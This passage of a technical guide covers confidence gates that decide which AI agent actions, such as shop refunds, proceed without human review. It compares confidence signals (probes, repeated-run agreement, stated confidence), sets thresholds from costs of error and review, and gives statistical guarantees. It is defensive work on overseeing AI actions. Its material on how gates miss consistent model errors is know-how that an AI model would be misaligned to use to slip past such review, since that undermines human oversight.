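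The engineer should draw related cases together, as whole products or whole days, because 40 refund requests caused by one faulty product are not 40 independent tests. Zhang and colleagues drew whole articles because several of their questions came from each one. Bickel and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated their 99% ranges by wrongly treating forecasts as independent, and that allowing for dependence would widen the ranges.

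The bootstrap fails if the log has no errors above the threshold, because every resample then has none either and the interval for the error rate shrinks to zero. A simple bound works better here. With no errors in *n* independent cases, the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence.

### Outcomes the company never sees

A gate's decisions affect which outcomes get logged. If the shop refuses a refund and nobody reviews the case, the log will never record whether the refund would have been right.

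Suppose the gate in the example of 1,000 actions has a threshold of 0.90 and the log contains outcomes only for the 500 actions that pass. The base rate then appears to be 97.4% instead of 82.7%. Resolution falls from 0.0326 to 0.0003 and AUROC from 0.83 to 0.67, although the score is the same. The missing outcomes also distort the measured effect of the ceiling, which removes all of the resolution on these 500 cases but less than half a percent on all 1,000.

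The remedy is to audit a random sample of the blocked actions. If a reviewer checks 100 of the 500, each reviewed action counts five times in every sum. The sample has to be random because a reviewer who picks suspicious cases will overestimate the error rate. The reviewer also shouldn't see the score, since a high score may encourage them to agree with it.

Outcomes can also be missing for passed actions. A customer who gets a refund by mistake has little reason to report it, so a shop that counts a refund as correct when nobody complains will undercount its errors. The shop should audit a random sample of paid refunds too.

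### Checking the top of the scale

A score can do well on AUROC and ECE and still be useless to a strict gate. Suppose the shop's log has these 1,000 actions:

| Score | Actions | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 400 | 80 | 80% |
| 0.96 | 500 | 480 | 4% |
| 0.995 | 100 | 96 | 4% |

AUROC is 0.90 and ECE is 0.0035, both excellent. But a gate at 0.99 passes 100 actions with four errors, eight times as many errors as the scores imply. It is no safer than a gate at 0.96, which passes six times as many actions.

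AUROC is high because 320 of the 344 wrong actions score 0.20, and almost every right action scores higher. ECE is low because the top group, whose scores are 0.035 too high, makes up only a tenth of the cases. On the ROC curve, the problem is visible only in the bottom left corner, where the point for the top group lies on the straight line from the origin to the next point. An auditor should enlarge that corner and list the error rates just above and just below the gate's threshold.

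Error rates this low take many cases to measure. Suppose the owner wants to know whether actions scored above 0.99 have an error rate of 0.5%, as the score implies, or 4%. The owner needs at least 156 independent cases to keep the chance of a wrong conclusion below 5%, whichever rate is true. The owner accepts the 0.5% rate if there are at most two errors and rejects it otherwise. This gives a 4.4% chance of rejecting the 0.5% rate when it is true and a 4.9% chance of accepting it when the true rate is 4%.

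Comparing the error rates of two groups in the log takes more cases. If the true rates are 0.5% and 4%, the owner needs roughly 300 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

These counts refer to cases near the top of the scale, which may be scarce. If one action in ten scores above 0.99, a random audit of all actions needs about 1,560 cases to include 156 of them, so sampling high scores separately and weighting them accordingly requires fewer audits. Finer distinctions soon become impractical, because telling an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1% with the same certainty takes more than 3,000 high-scoring cases. If a gate passes 20 of these a day, collecting enough would take about five months, even if every one were audited.

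## Choosing a confidence signal that separates right from wrong answers

An audit may show that the original score was already too coarse or too weak for the gate before any code changed it. The engineer then needs a different signal, because removing a ceiling or recalibrating won't help. This problem is common when the score is the model's own numerical rating of its answer, because language models use only a few of the available numbers.

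### How models use a scale from 0 to 100

Dai and Wang (*Beyond 0–100*, 2026) asked six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of its answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68%.

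Gemini rated about two thirds of its answers 100, but only 79% of those were right. Even a gate set at 100, the highest possible threshold, would pass all of them, including the 21% that were wrong.

Dai and Wang also report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Gemini was right in 78% of all cases and 79% of those with its top score, and with so small a difference, its AUROC can't be above about 0.57. Averaging over three sets of questions might explain part of the gap. The counts of distinct scores don't depend on the AUROC, so they are more reliable.

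Other scales helped a little. Dai and Wang tried scales that ended at 5, 10, 20 and 50. They judged each with a measure from psychology that compares how well confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well the model does the task. All seven models in this comparison did best on the scale from 0 to 20, but the gain over the usual scale was only 0.03 to 0.08 (from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2). The measure cuts each scale near its top, at 90% or 95%, so part of the gain may depend on which side of the cut the numbers a model uses most fall. A scale from 0 to 20 also has only 21 values, so it can't give a gate many more thresholds.

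Unusual rating ranges gave worse results. On a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's score on the same measure fell from 0.92 to 0.69, because the models' ratings stayed near the top of the scale instead of spreading across it. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings were still multiples of five, although only 15 of the 74 possible ratings are. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of one model's ratings were clearly outside the range.

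### Small models that are almost always certain

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested seven such models on 524 trivia questions. Cacioli preregistered the prediction that, on average, more than 60% of the stated confidences would be 95 or higher. The average share was 91.7%, and the lowest for any model was 72.4%. Two models never stated a confidence below 50. Under the same prompt, the models answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly.

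AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, slightly better than chance, and most of that margin came from the few answers below the top of the scale. A score that is nearly the same for nine answers in ten gives a gate little basis for telling them apart. Some information did survive, since stated confidence, averaged over the seven models, was lower for harder questions, with a correlation of 0.50.

Cacioli also tried a scale of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". With this scale, five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. Cacioli told the models to rate "the answer above" without first asking them for an answer, which may explain the low accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about worded scales in general. The numeric prompt was a one-sentence request for a percentage, and a longer prompt might spread the scores out more. Cacioli also used only trivia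 questions and always took each model's most likely output.

### More thresholds from ten calls

Stated confidence may rank cases well and still leave a gate few thresholds to choose from. Sun and colleagues measured this for nine models on three sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 25 usable model-dataset pairs.

They first converted each stated confidence into the probability of "yes", so a "no" with 95% confidence became 0.05. A gate that uses an LLM judge needs the same step. If the judge rejects a refund with 95% confidence, code that reads only the 0.95 will pay it.

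The converted score separated "yes" cases from "no" cases well, averaging 0.80 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. This is only indirect evidence of how well it would work for a gate, which has to separate right answers from wrong ones. The score also gave the gate just 1 to 13 acceptance levels, with a median of six. In the median pair, 58% of the test cases shared one level. If that level is the highest, the gate can automate either at least 58% of the cases or none.

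To get a finer score, Sun and colleagues called the model ten times per case, using either rewordings of the question or narrower questions, such as whether the passage explicitly supports the answer. A logistic regression then combined the ten results. Because it gives them different weights, even coarse results can combine into many distinct scores. With the narrower questions, the median number of score levels rose to 228 and the highest to 282. The largest group of cases with the same score shrank from a median of 58% of the test set to 3%.

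More thresholds didn't always improve decisions. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the error rate was lower with the single stated confidence in 12 pairs and with the combined score in 10. The combined score helped weak models most. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, it cut the average error rate from 0.257 to 0.099. The combined score often made the ranking worse for models that were already right more than 90% of the time.

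Two simpler ways to get more distinct values failed. Adding random noise to the stated scores left coverage unchanged in 17 of the 18 pairs tested. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six pairs tested, and in one of them the ranking was no better than chance. The combined score needs ten calls instead of one, at least 155 labelled cases, and fitted weights. On one dataset, a high score pointed to "yes" for some of the narrower questions and "no" for others, so a plain average of them was close to useless.

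For a strong model, it is safer to keep the stated confidence and use a second signal only to break ties. Suppose 500 of the shop's 1,000 refunds have a stated confidence of 0.95, and 450 of those are right. The system runs the model again on these 500. In 300 cases every run proposes the same refund, and 288 of them are right (96%). In the other 200 the runs disagree, and 162 are right (81%). This split adds (0.3 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5) × (0.96 − 0.81)² = 0.0027 to the resolution. Every old threshold works as before, and the shop pays for extra calls in only half of its cases.

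### Six kinds of signal on the same answers

Alves and Vermeersch offer the most direct comparison for a gate, because they scored one small model's answers in several ways and counted how many answers could be automated using each score. They used the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Most of the questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which a short passage contains the answer. A program marked an answer right if it contained a reference answer or shared most of its words.

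Their probe is a simple linear classifier. It takes the 2,304 numbers in the model's last layer at the end of an answer, multiplies each by a fitted weight, adds them up with a constant and converts the sum into a probability. Alves and Vermeersch fitted the weights on about 75,000 graded answers, which took less than two minutes once they had stored the internal states.

They compared the probe with five other kinds of signal:

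- a classifier that sees only the text of the passage, question and answer (they built three, and the tables show the one with the highest coverage at 95% accuracy);
- the average token probability of the answer;
- Laya, an open model built to return the probability of a "yes" instead of writing text;
- an LLM judge, which was the same Gemma model in a separate call;
- the confidence that the model stated with its answer.

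| Signal | ECE | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Text classifier | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| LLM judge | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

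Before recalibration, the probe had the highest resolution, but its Brier score was 0.16, the same as always predicting the base rate. Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and gave it the best Brier score of any signal. Recalibration could do little to improve the stated confidence, because its reliability term was already close to zero and its resolution was poor.

Two things made the probe's scores too low. The training set had about three right answers for every wrong one, so Alves and Vermeersch gave each right answer a third of the weight. This divides the odds by three, so an answer with a 90% chance of being right (odds of 9 to 1) gets a score of 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). The test questions also had more reference answers than the training questions, so more answers counted as right. Grading the test answers against a single reference roughly halved the probe's reliability term,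 to 0.03.

The next table shows how many answers each signal could automate if at least 90% or 95% of the automated answers had to be correct. The last column is for questions from six other datasets.

| Signal | AUROC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Text classifier | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 0.3% |
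| Token probability | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| LLM judge | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The stated confidence took only eight values across 10,705 answers, and no threshold on it reached 90% accuracy. The judge's scores took 13 values. Accepting every answer the judge scored at 0.5 or higher would automate about 87% of the answers with 87% accuracy, but raising the accuracy to 90% cut coverage to 0.5%. Laya had the same resolution as the judge but covered 57.3% of the answers at 90% accuracy, because its scores were spread over a continuous range. An engineer therefore can't choose a signal by resolution alone.

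The gap between the probe and the other signals is much wider at the 95% target than in AUROC. Some of the highest scores from the text classifier and the token probability went to wrong answers, so both needed a very high threshold to reach 95%.

Choosing a threshold and measuring its coverage on the same answers can make a signal look better than it is. Alves and Vermeersch checked for this by choosing the threshold on nine tenths of the answers and testing it on the remaining tenth, ten times over. The probe's coverage hardly changed, from 62.1% to 61.9%. But one of the text classifiers, with a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on the held-out answers.

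### How far the probe's result carries

On the six other datasets, the model answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 81% before. Without retraining, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83, still the highest of any signal. Its coverage at 95% accuracy fell to 20.7%. Even that is a best case, because Alves and Vermeersch picked the threshold on the same answers they tested it on. With the threshold left at 0.5, accuracy among automated answers dropped from 95% to 88%. More wrong answers and weaker separation both contributed to this drop, but the data can't show how much each did.

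These results are for one small model, and 98.5% of the test questions came from SQuAD. The other 164 were about common misconceptions. On those, the judge had an AUROC of 0.66 and the probe 0.62, but the sample is too small to rank them. The judge was also only as capable as the model it judged, so a larger judge might do much better.

The comparison also favours the trained signals because the probe and the text classifiers learned from graded answers to questions like those in the test, while the token probability, Laya, the judge and the stated confidence had no such training. The trained signals may also have learned some of the grading program's quirks. Egen AI, the consulting company that employs both authors, funded the study, and the code isn't public. The probe's lead may differ in size elsewhere, but other work also finds that internal states predict correctness better than stated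 confidence does.

### Internal states of reasoning models

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested two open models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They trained a probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict whether an answer would be right. The probe uses the model's internal state after the reasoning ends and just before the answer begins. They tested the probe on four sets of factual questions, three of them from datasets not used to train it.

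The probe beat the stated confidence on ECE, AUROC and Brier score for both models and all four datasets. On one unseen dataset, Qwen3's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.81, while the probe had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.91. So a probe can be well calibrated, although the one in Alves and Vermeersch was badly calibrated before scaling.

The choice of layer may also matter. Xi and colleagues' probes worked best about 60% to 65% of the way through the model and got worse on unseen datasets towards the last layer. Alves and Vermeersch used the last layer, so a middle layer might have worked better on their six other datasets.

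For Qwen3, the average probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers poorly, with an AUROC of 0.64 on the trivia questions and 0.59 on the other datasets, far below the 0.80 that Alves and Vermeersch found. A reasoning model usually reaches its answer before it writes the final line, so it probably gives the tokens in that line a probability near 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

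Stated confidence was also sometimes unavailable. On one dataset, Qwen3 gave a usable number for only 72% of its answers. A gate needs a rule for the rest, and the safe rule is to send them to review.

The probe mainly learned which questions the model could answer. It was much weaker at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, with an AUROC of about 0.65. This matters little for a gate that receives one proposed refund per request, but it makes the probe a poor way to choose between five proposals for the same request.

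The probe also missed errors that the model made consistently. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3 multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When it chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. If the shop's assistant has misunderstood the returns policy, it will probably misapply it and receive the same high score each time. A check that doesn't depend on the model, such as comparing the refund with the order record, is more likely to catch this.

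Xi and colleagues also got some of the probe's information into text by replacing the confidence stated in Qwen3's answers with the probe's scores, then training the base version of the model on the result. On the unseen datasets, the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Isotonic regression on the old stated confidence reduced the ECE only to 0.274 and left the AUROC unchanged. A team that can train its own model could use this method if its gate receives only text.

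### Agreement between repeated answers

Without access to a model's internal states, a system can run the model several times and measure how often the answers agree. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model 16 times on each of 1,500 hard factual questions. Agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 for the model's stated confidence and 0.596 for its token probability of "True" when asked whether the answer was right. The stated confidence and the probability of "True" were both close to certainty for almost every answer.

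The method works better for some models than others. In a smaller test with 200 questions per task, the AUROC of agreement was only 0.591 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.498 for a version further trained on human preferences. Rewording a question also changed the main model's agreement score by 0.16 on average, which is enough to move many cases across a threshold.

Agreement has a limited number of levels too. With 16 runs, the highest score below full agreement is 15 out of 16, or 0.94, so a gate with a threshold above that requires all 16 runs to agree. A mistake repeated in every run also gets the top score. Agreement between agent runs is easy to check when the action is structured. Two refund proposals match if they are for the same order and amount, whereas Matta and colleagues had to use a language model to decide whether two written answers meant the same thing.

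### Asking about effort instead of confidence

A system limited to text can also ask the model to rate something other than its confidence. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues had 12 models do 38 kinds of task, from coding to moral judgment, and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven measures, including confidence, the effort the task took and their ability to do it.

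Ratings of effort and ability often predicted mistakes better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best of the seven ratings had a higher AUROC than confidence, by about 10 percentage points for commercial models and 8 for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated, because picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results favors ratings that did well by chance. But effort was most often the best rating, and it also had the best average resolution and the lowest calibration error. It worked best on tasks that need reasoning, while confidence and ability did better on factual recall.

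Part of the advantage could come from recognizing hard kinds of task rather than bad answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for question and answer length and for outside ratings of difficulty, and found that the signal kept most of its predictive value. A shop whose agent only handles refunds should still run its own test, because all its cases are the same kind of task.

Asking for several ratings adds only a few words of output. Compared with confidence alone, a fitted combination of all seven ratings raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, depending on model type and task difficulty, while a plain average lowered it by about 0.1.

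### Larger commercial models

The stated confidence of large models seems to separate right from wrong answers better than that of small ones. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2, while Cacioli's small models reached at most 0.68, although on different questions. The extra self-ratings also added less for commercial models than for open ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the newest commercial models in these comparisons, but their makers have since released stronger ones.

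Larger models' scores aren't much finer. GPT-5.2 used 21 distinct values and Gemini 17, about as many as the open models. The ranking also depends heavily on the task. In the biology test by Igoe and colleagues described earlier, the newer GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 had AUROCs of only about 0.74 and 0.75. Anyone who switches to a newer model should count the distinct values in a few hundred of its scores before relying on any of these figures.

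### Choosing by access

The right signal depends first on what the system can read from the model.

| Access | Signal to try first | Extra cost per case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | Probe | Almost none | Needs thousands of labelled answers |
| Token probabilities | Average over the answer's own tokens | Little or none | Weak for reasoning models |
| Text only | Agreement between runs | Several calls | Misses consistent mistakes |

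If the engineer has access to the model's internal states, a probe is the best choice on the present evidence. The engineer should try several layers, train the probe without weighting right and wrong answers differently, and apply Platt scaling if the scores are still poorly calibrated. Neither study of probes tested how few labelled answers are enough. A team that has only a few hundred should start with one of the other signals while collecting more.

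When confidence is averaged from token probabilities, its usefulness depends on which tokens are included. Alves and Vermeersch got an AUROC of 0.80 from the tokens of the short answer alone, but 0.64 when they included the surrounding formatting and a longer explanation. For a refund, the average should use the tokens for the decision and the amount. The scores also tend to cluster near 1. In the two models that Sun and colleagues could test, between 65% and 94% of scores were above 0.99, so the gate should accept thresholds such as 0.9995. With a fixed set of 200 thresholds, one model could automate at most 5% of its cases at a 5% error rate. Temperature scaling raised this to at least 63%, but only because it spread the scores across those thresholds.

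If only the model's text is available, the choice depends on the budget for calls and labels. Agreement between runs gives a score without labels, but setting the threshold requires them. If extra calls are too expensive, a fitted combination of confidence, effort and ability ratings needs just one call. A text classifier is another option for a team with thousands of labelled cases of the same kind, but in Alves and Vermeersch it was almost useless at the 95% target on unfamiliar datasets. A single stated confidence should be the last resort for a strict gate, unless answers with the top score have been right often enough in the team's own log.

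Whatever access the engineer has, they should score the same labelled cases with two or three candidate signals and compare their coverage at the accuracy the gate requires. Choosing each threshold on one half of the cases and measuring coverage on the other half prevents a threshold that fits the first half by chance from skewing the comparison.

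## Setting the threshold from the costs of error and review

Even with a good signal, someone has to choose the score above which an action goes ahead without review. Many owners pick a round number such as 0.90 or 0.95. Meteorologists have a better method, because forecast users have to decide when a chance of bad weather justifies a precaution.

### The cost-loss rule

A road authority can grit a road at a cost *C*. If it doesn't and ice forms, it loses *L*. When the chance of ice is *q*, not gritting costs *qL* on average, while gritting always costs *C*. Gritting is therefore cheaper on average when *q* is above *C*/*L*, the cost-loss ratio.

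In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks credits this model to a 1950 paper by Thompson and mentions similar ones from 1922. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson lists ratios from real decisions: 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, 0.03 for drying raisins, and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners. These ratios are all low, so these users should act even when the chance of bad weather is quite small.

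For a gate, the event is a wrong action and the precaution is human review. If the score *p* is calibrated, the chance of an error is 1 − *p*, and letting the action through costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. The gate should therefore act without review when

*p* > 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost)

If the two sides are equal, reviewing and acting cost the same.

Some gate owners can't put a price on an error. Richardson (2022), in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, points out that such users still know how much false alarms matter to them compared with missed events. A gate's owner can decide how many reviews are worth doing to prevent one error. If that number is 50, the threshold is 1 − 1/50, or 0.98.

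In the model, the precaution removes the loss completely, which for a gate means that review catches every error. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of errors, the threshold becomes 1 − *C*/(*dL*). With a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 100, it falls from 0.99 to 0.98 if reviewers catch half of the errors, because each review prevents less loss on average. The share may also depend on the threshold, since reviewers who have to approve everything tend to rubber-stamp.

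The rule also minimizes the average cost, which is the wrong aim if one error could close the business. It treats each decision separately, which Wilks contrasts with the case of a farmer who protects a crop night after night and can lose it only once. An agent's early mistake can spoil every later step of a task, so the error cost should include that damage.

### Pricing the 1,000 actions

In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, suppose a review costs 1 and an error costs 100. The threshold is then 0.99. The table compares the original scores with the two changed versions.

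| Score that the gate receives | Threshold | Actions passed | Errors passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (review everything) | – | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Original | 0.99 | 200 | 1 | 900 |
| With a ceiling of 0.95 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| With a ceiling of 0.95 | 0.95 | 500 | 13 | 1,800 |
| With log-odds halved | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| With log-odds halved | 0.909 | 200 | 1 | 900 |

The original score saves 100 compared with reviewing everything. Under the ceiling, the owner can at best match the cost of reviewing everything. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 lets through 500 actions, which saves 500 in reviews but adds 13 errors at a cost of 1,300, for a net loss of 800. Halving the log-odds (temperature scaling with *T* = 2) keeps the original saving once the owner moves the threshold.

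The costs don't have to be exact. With the original scores, any error cost between 25 and 200 reviews leads to the same decisions, because the threshold then falls between 0.96 and 0.995, where there are no scores.

### Relative economic value

A saving of 100 is hard to judge without knowing how much a better score could save. Relative economic value measures the saving as a share of the largest possible one:

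value = (baseline cost − cost with the score) ÷ (baseline cost − cost with a perfect score)

The baseline is the cheaper of reviewing everything, which costs 1,000 in the example, and reviewing nothing, which costs 17,300. A perfect score would send only the 173 wrong actions to review, at a cost of 173. The original score's value is (1,000 − 900) ÷ (1,000 − 173) = 0.12. With the threshold at 0.95, the capped score's value is −0.97, so the owner would do better to ignore it.

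The value depends on the owner's costs. The next table uses the best threshold for each score and each error cost.

| Error cost, in reviews | Value of the original score | Value with a ceiling of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

The ceiling does no harm to an owner for whom an error costs less than 25 reviews. It removes part of the value when an error costs between 25 and about 38 reviews, and all of the value from there up to 200. As calculated earlier, the Brier score hardly changes, because it averages over owners with every possible cost-loss ratio.

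Richardson gives an example of the same averaging. Forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, an event with a frequency of 2%, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, which means their Brier score was 6% better than that of always forecasting the base rate. Yet users with low cost-loss ratios could get up to about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast.

Simplifying a forecast first harms users with extreme cost-loss ratios. Wilks gives a hypothetical set of calibrated forecasts, in steps of 10%, for an event that happens 30% of the time. Suppose a user pays 5 for protection and loses 100 if the event happens without it. Protecting whenever the forecast is 10% or more costs 3.55 per decision on average. If the forecaster issues only a yes-or-no warning, with "yes" for forecasts of 30% or more, following the warnings costs 5.85. Always protecting costs 5, so following the warnings is worse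 for this user than having no forecast.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an ensemble, whose forecasts together give a probability, with another model's single yes-or-no forecast. For unusually warm conditions one day ahead, the single forecast had value for cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios from 0.01 to 0.71. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the wider range isn't due to the probabilities alone.

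Published values are often calculated at the best possible threshold. In *GenCast*, a paper on a machine-learning weather model, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) compute the value at every threshold and report the highest, because ensembles are rarely perfectly calibrated. This figure can't fall below zero, since the options include always protecting and never protecting. The value at the threshold a gate uses can be negative, so the gate's owner should compute that too.

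### How many forecasts a strict gate needs

An ensemble's probability for an event is usually the share of its members that predict it, so an ensemble with *M* members can give only *M* + 1 different probabilities. *MW-Nowcast* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), for example, evaluates rain forecasts with four members, which allow only 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The best option for a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 is then either to act when at least one member predicts the event or to always act.

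A gate that counts approvals from repeated judge calls has the same limit. Suppose each call independently approves an action with a probability equal to the action's true chance of being right. The table shows the cheapest rule that lets some of the 1,000 actions through, at the same prices as before and excluding the cost of the calls.

| Judge calls per action | Approvals required | Actions passed | Errors passed | Total cost |
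|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 422 | 15.5 | 2,125 |
| 50 | 50 | 195 | 2.3 | 1,039 |
| 100 | 100 | 126 | 0.8 | 955 |
| 200 | 198 | 188 | 1.1 | 919 |

With ten calls, actions approved by all ten score 1.00, but 3.7% of these actions are wrong. Even with 50 calls, reviewing everything is cheaper. Real calls to the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their results would be worse than those in the table.

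Richardson (2001), in *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems*, found a similar dependence on cost in an idealized study of weather ensembles. Increasing the ensemble from 10 to 50 members helped users in general. Beyond 50, the gains for a rare event went mainly to users with low cost-loss ratios. Several hundred members could still be worthwhile when the event had a frequency of 1% and most users had low ratios. Richardson adds that about ten members shouldn't be expected to give reliable probabilities, even if the underlying distribution is perfectly reliable.

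Most of this does not show up in the Brier score. According to Ferro, the expected Brier score of an ensemble with *m* members equals that of an infinite ensemble plus a penalty *A*/*m*, where *A* depends on the forecasts. Going from 50 to 100 members reduces the penalty only from 2% of *A* to 1%. A team that uses the Brier score to choose the number of runs will probably stop too early for a strict gate.

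### Thresholds from costs and from labelled cases

The cost rule compares the score with a probability, so the score has to be calibrated near the threshold. Errors elsewhere on the scale don't matter as long as they leave cases on the correct side of the threshold. For example, if the threshold is above 0.50, a case scored 0.30 that should have been scored 0.50 goes to review either way.

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) describes how to adjust the threshold for a forecast that isn't calibrated. The user finds the forecast value at which the observed frequency of the event equals the cost-loss ratio, and acts when the forecast is at or above that value. In the example with halved log-odds, the action scores 0.934, but actions with that score are right 99.5% of the time, so it should pass even though the nominal threshold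 is 0.99.

The other approach starts from a target error rate. The owner uses a sample of labelled cases to pick the lowest threshold at which the passed cases meet the target. This requires only that higher scores go with fewer errors, so the individual values can be meaningless. *Seamless Prediction of High-Impact Weather Events* (Ben Bouallègue, 2023) discusses an example, the extreme forecast index, which runs from −1 to 1. No single value of the index has a known statistical meaning, but users can still act when it exceeds a chosen threshold.

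The two approaches can give different answers even with perfect data, because a target error rate is an average over all passed actions, while the cost rule applies to each action. With a target of 3%, the owner of the original scores would pass 500 actions, since 2.6% of them are wrong. But 4% of the actions scored 0.96 are wrong, so passing one costs 4 on average, while reviewing it costs 1. Passing these actions instead of reviewing them meets the target but doubles the total cost from 900 to 1,800.

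An owner who knows the costs and has labelled cases can combine the approaches by computing the total cost at each possible threshold and choosing the threshold with the lowest total. This minimizes cost directly and only requires the confidence scores to rank cases well. A target error rate makes more sense when a contract or regulator sets it, or when nobody can agree on the cost of an error.

### Guarantees from a finite sample

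A threshold that meets the target in the labelled sample may miss it on new cases, because the owner chose it for doing well on that sample. Two statistical methods account for this, but both assume that new cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones.

*Conformal risk control* limits the share of all actions that are both wrong and passed. With *n* labelled cases and a limit α, the owner picks the lowest threshold at which

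(wrong cases passed in the sample + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next, unseen case as a passed error. The formula guarantees that, averaged over possible samples and new cases, at most a share α of actions will be wrong and pass. This works because raising the threshold can never increase the number of passed errors. Raising it can increase the error rate *among passed actions*, so the formula can't guarantee a limit on that rate.

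*Learn-then-test* gives a procedure that approves a threshold with too high an error rate in at most 5% of samples. The owner lists candidate thresholds before looking at the outcomes, then tests them one at a time, starting with the strictest. Each test calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. If that probability is at most 5%, the threshold passes and the owner tests the next strictest. The search stops at the first failure.

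Suppose the 1,000 actions are the labelled sample and the limit is a 3% error rate among passed actions. At a threshold of 0.99, the original scores pass 200 actions with one error. If the true error rate were 3%, the probability of one error or none would be only 1.6%, so this threshold meets the test. The next lower threshold passes 500 actions with 13 errors. At a true rate of 3%, the probability of 13 or fewer would be about 36%, so this threshold fails. The search stops there, and the gate uses the 0.99 threshold, automating 200 actions.

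With the ceiling in place, the first level that passes any actions passes 500, including 13 errors. That level fails, so the gate automates nothing. Conformal risk control with a limit of 1% gives the same two results, because the values it compares with that limit are 2 ÷ 1,001 = 0.2% and 14 ÷ 1,001 = 1.4%.

Ties therefore leave the guarantees intact but can reduce a gate's coverage to zero. They can also lead to a bug that breaks the guarantees. Suppose an engineer sorts the labelled cases by capped score, and the 200 that originally scored 0.995 happen to come first in the file. The engineer sees one error in the top 200 and sets the threshold to the score of the 200th case, which is 0.95. The live gate then passes all 500 tied actions. To prevent this, the code that counts errors should apply the gate's comparison to each candidate threshold instead of counting rows in a sorted list.

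Meeting a 1% error limit takes about 300 passed cases without an error, so the 200 top-scored actions in the example are too few to meet it. With a limit this strict, a first candidate threshold that passes only a few dozen cases will fail for lack of data, so the list should begin with one that passes a few hundred.

### Different actions and a middle band

If errors differ in cost, one threshold can't suit them all. Suppose a review costs the refund shop $3 and a wrong refund costs it the full amount refunded.

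| Refund | Threshold |
|---|---|
| $20 | 0.85 |
| $60 | 0.95 |
| $300 | 0.99 |
| $3,000 | 0.999 |

If confidence is capped at 0.95, every refund over $60 goes to review, whatever its original score. A database lookup is never worth reviewing if an error would cost less than $3 to fix.

Using a separate threshold for each type of action requires a score calibrated for that type. In an earlier example, lookups and refunds both scored 0.80, but the lookups were right 90% of the time and the refunds 70%. An owner who sets thresholds from labelled cases needs a separate sample for each type. With three types and a limit of 1%, that means about 300 passed cases per type.

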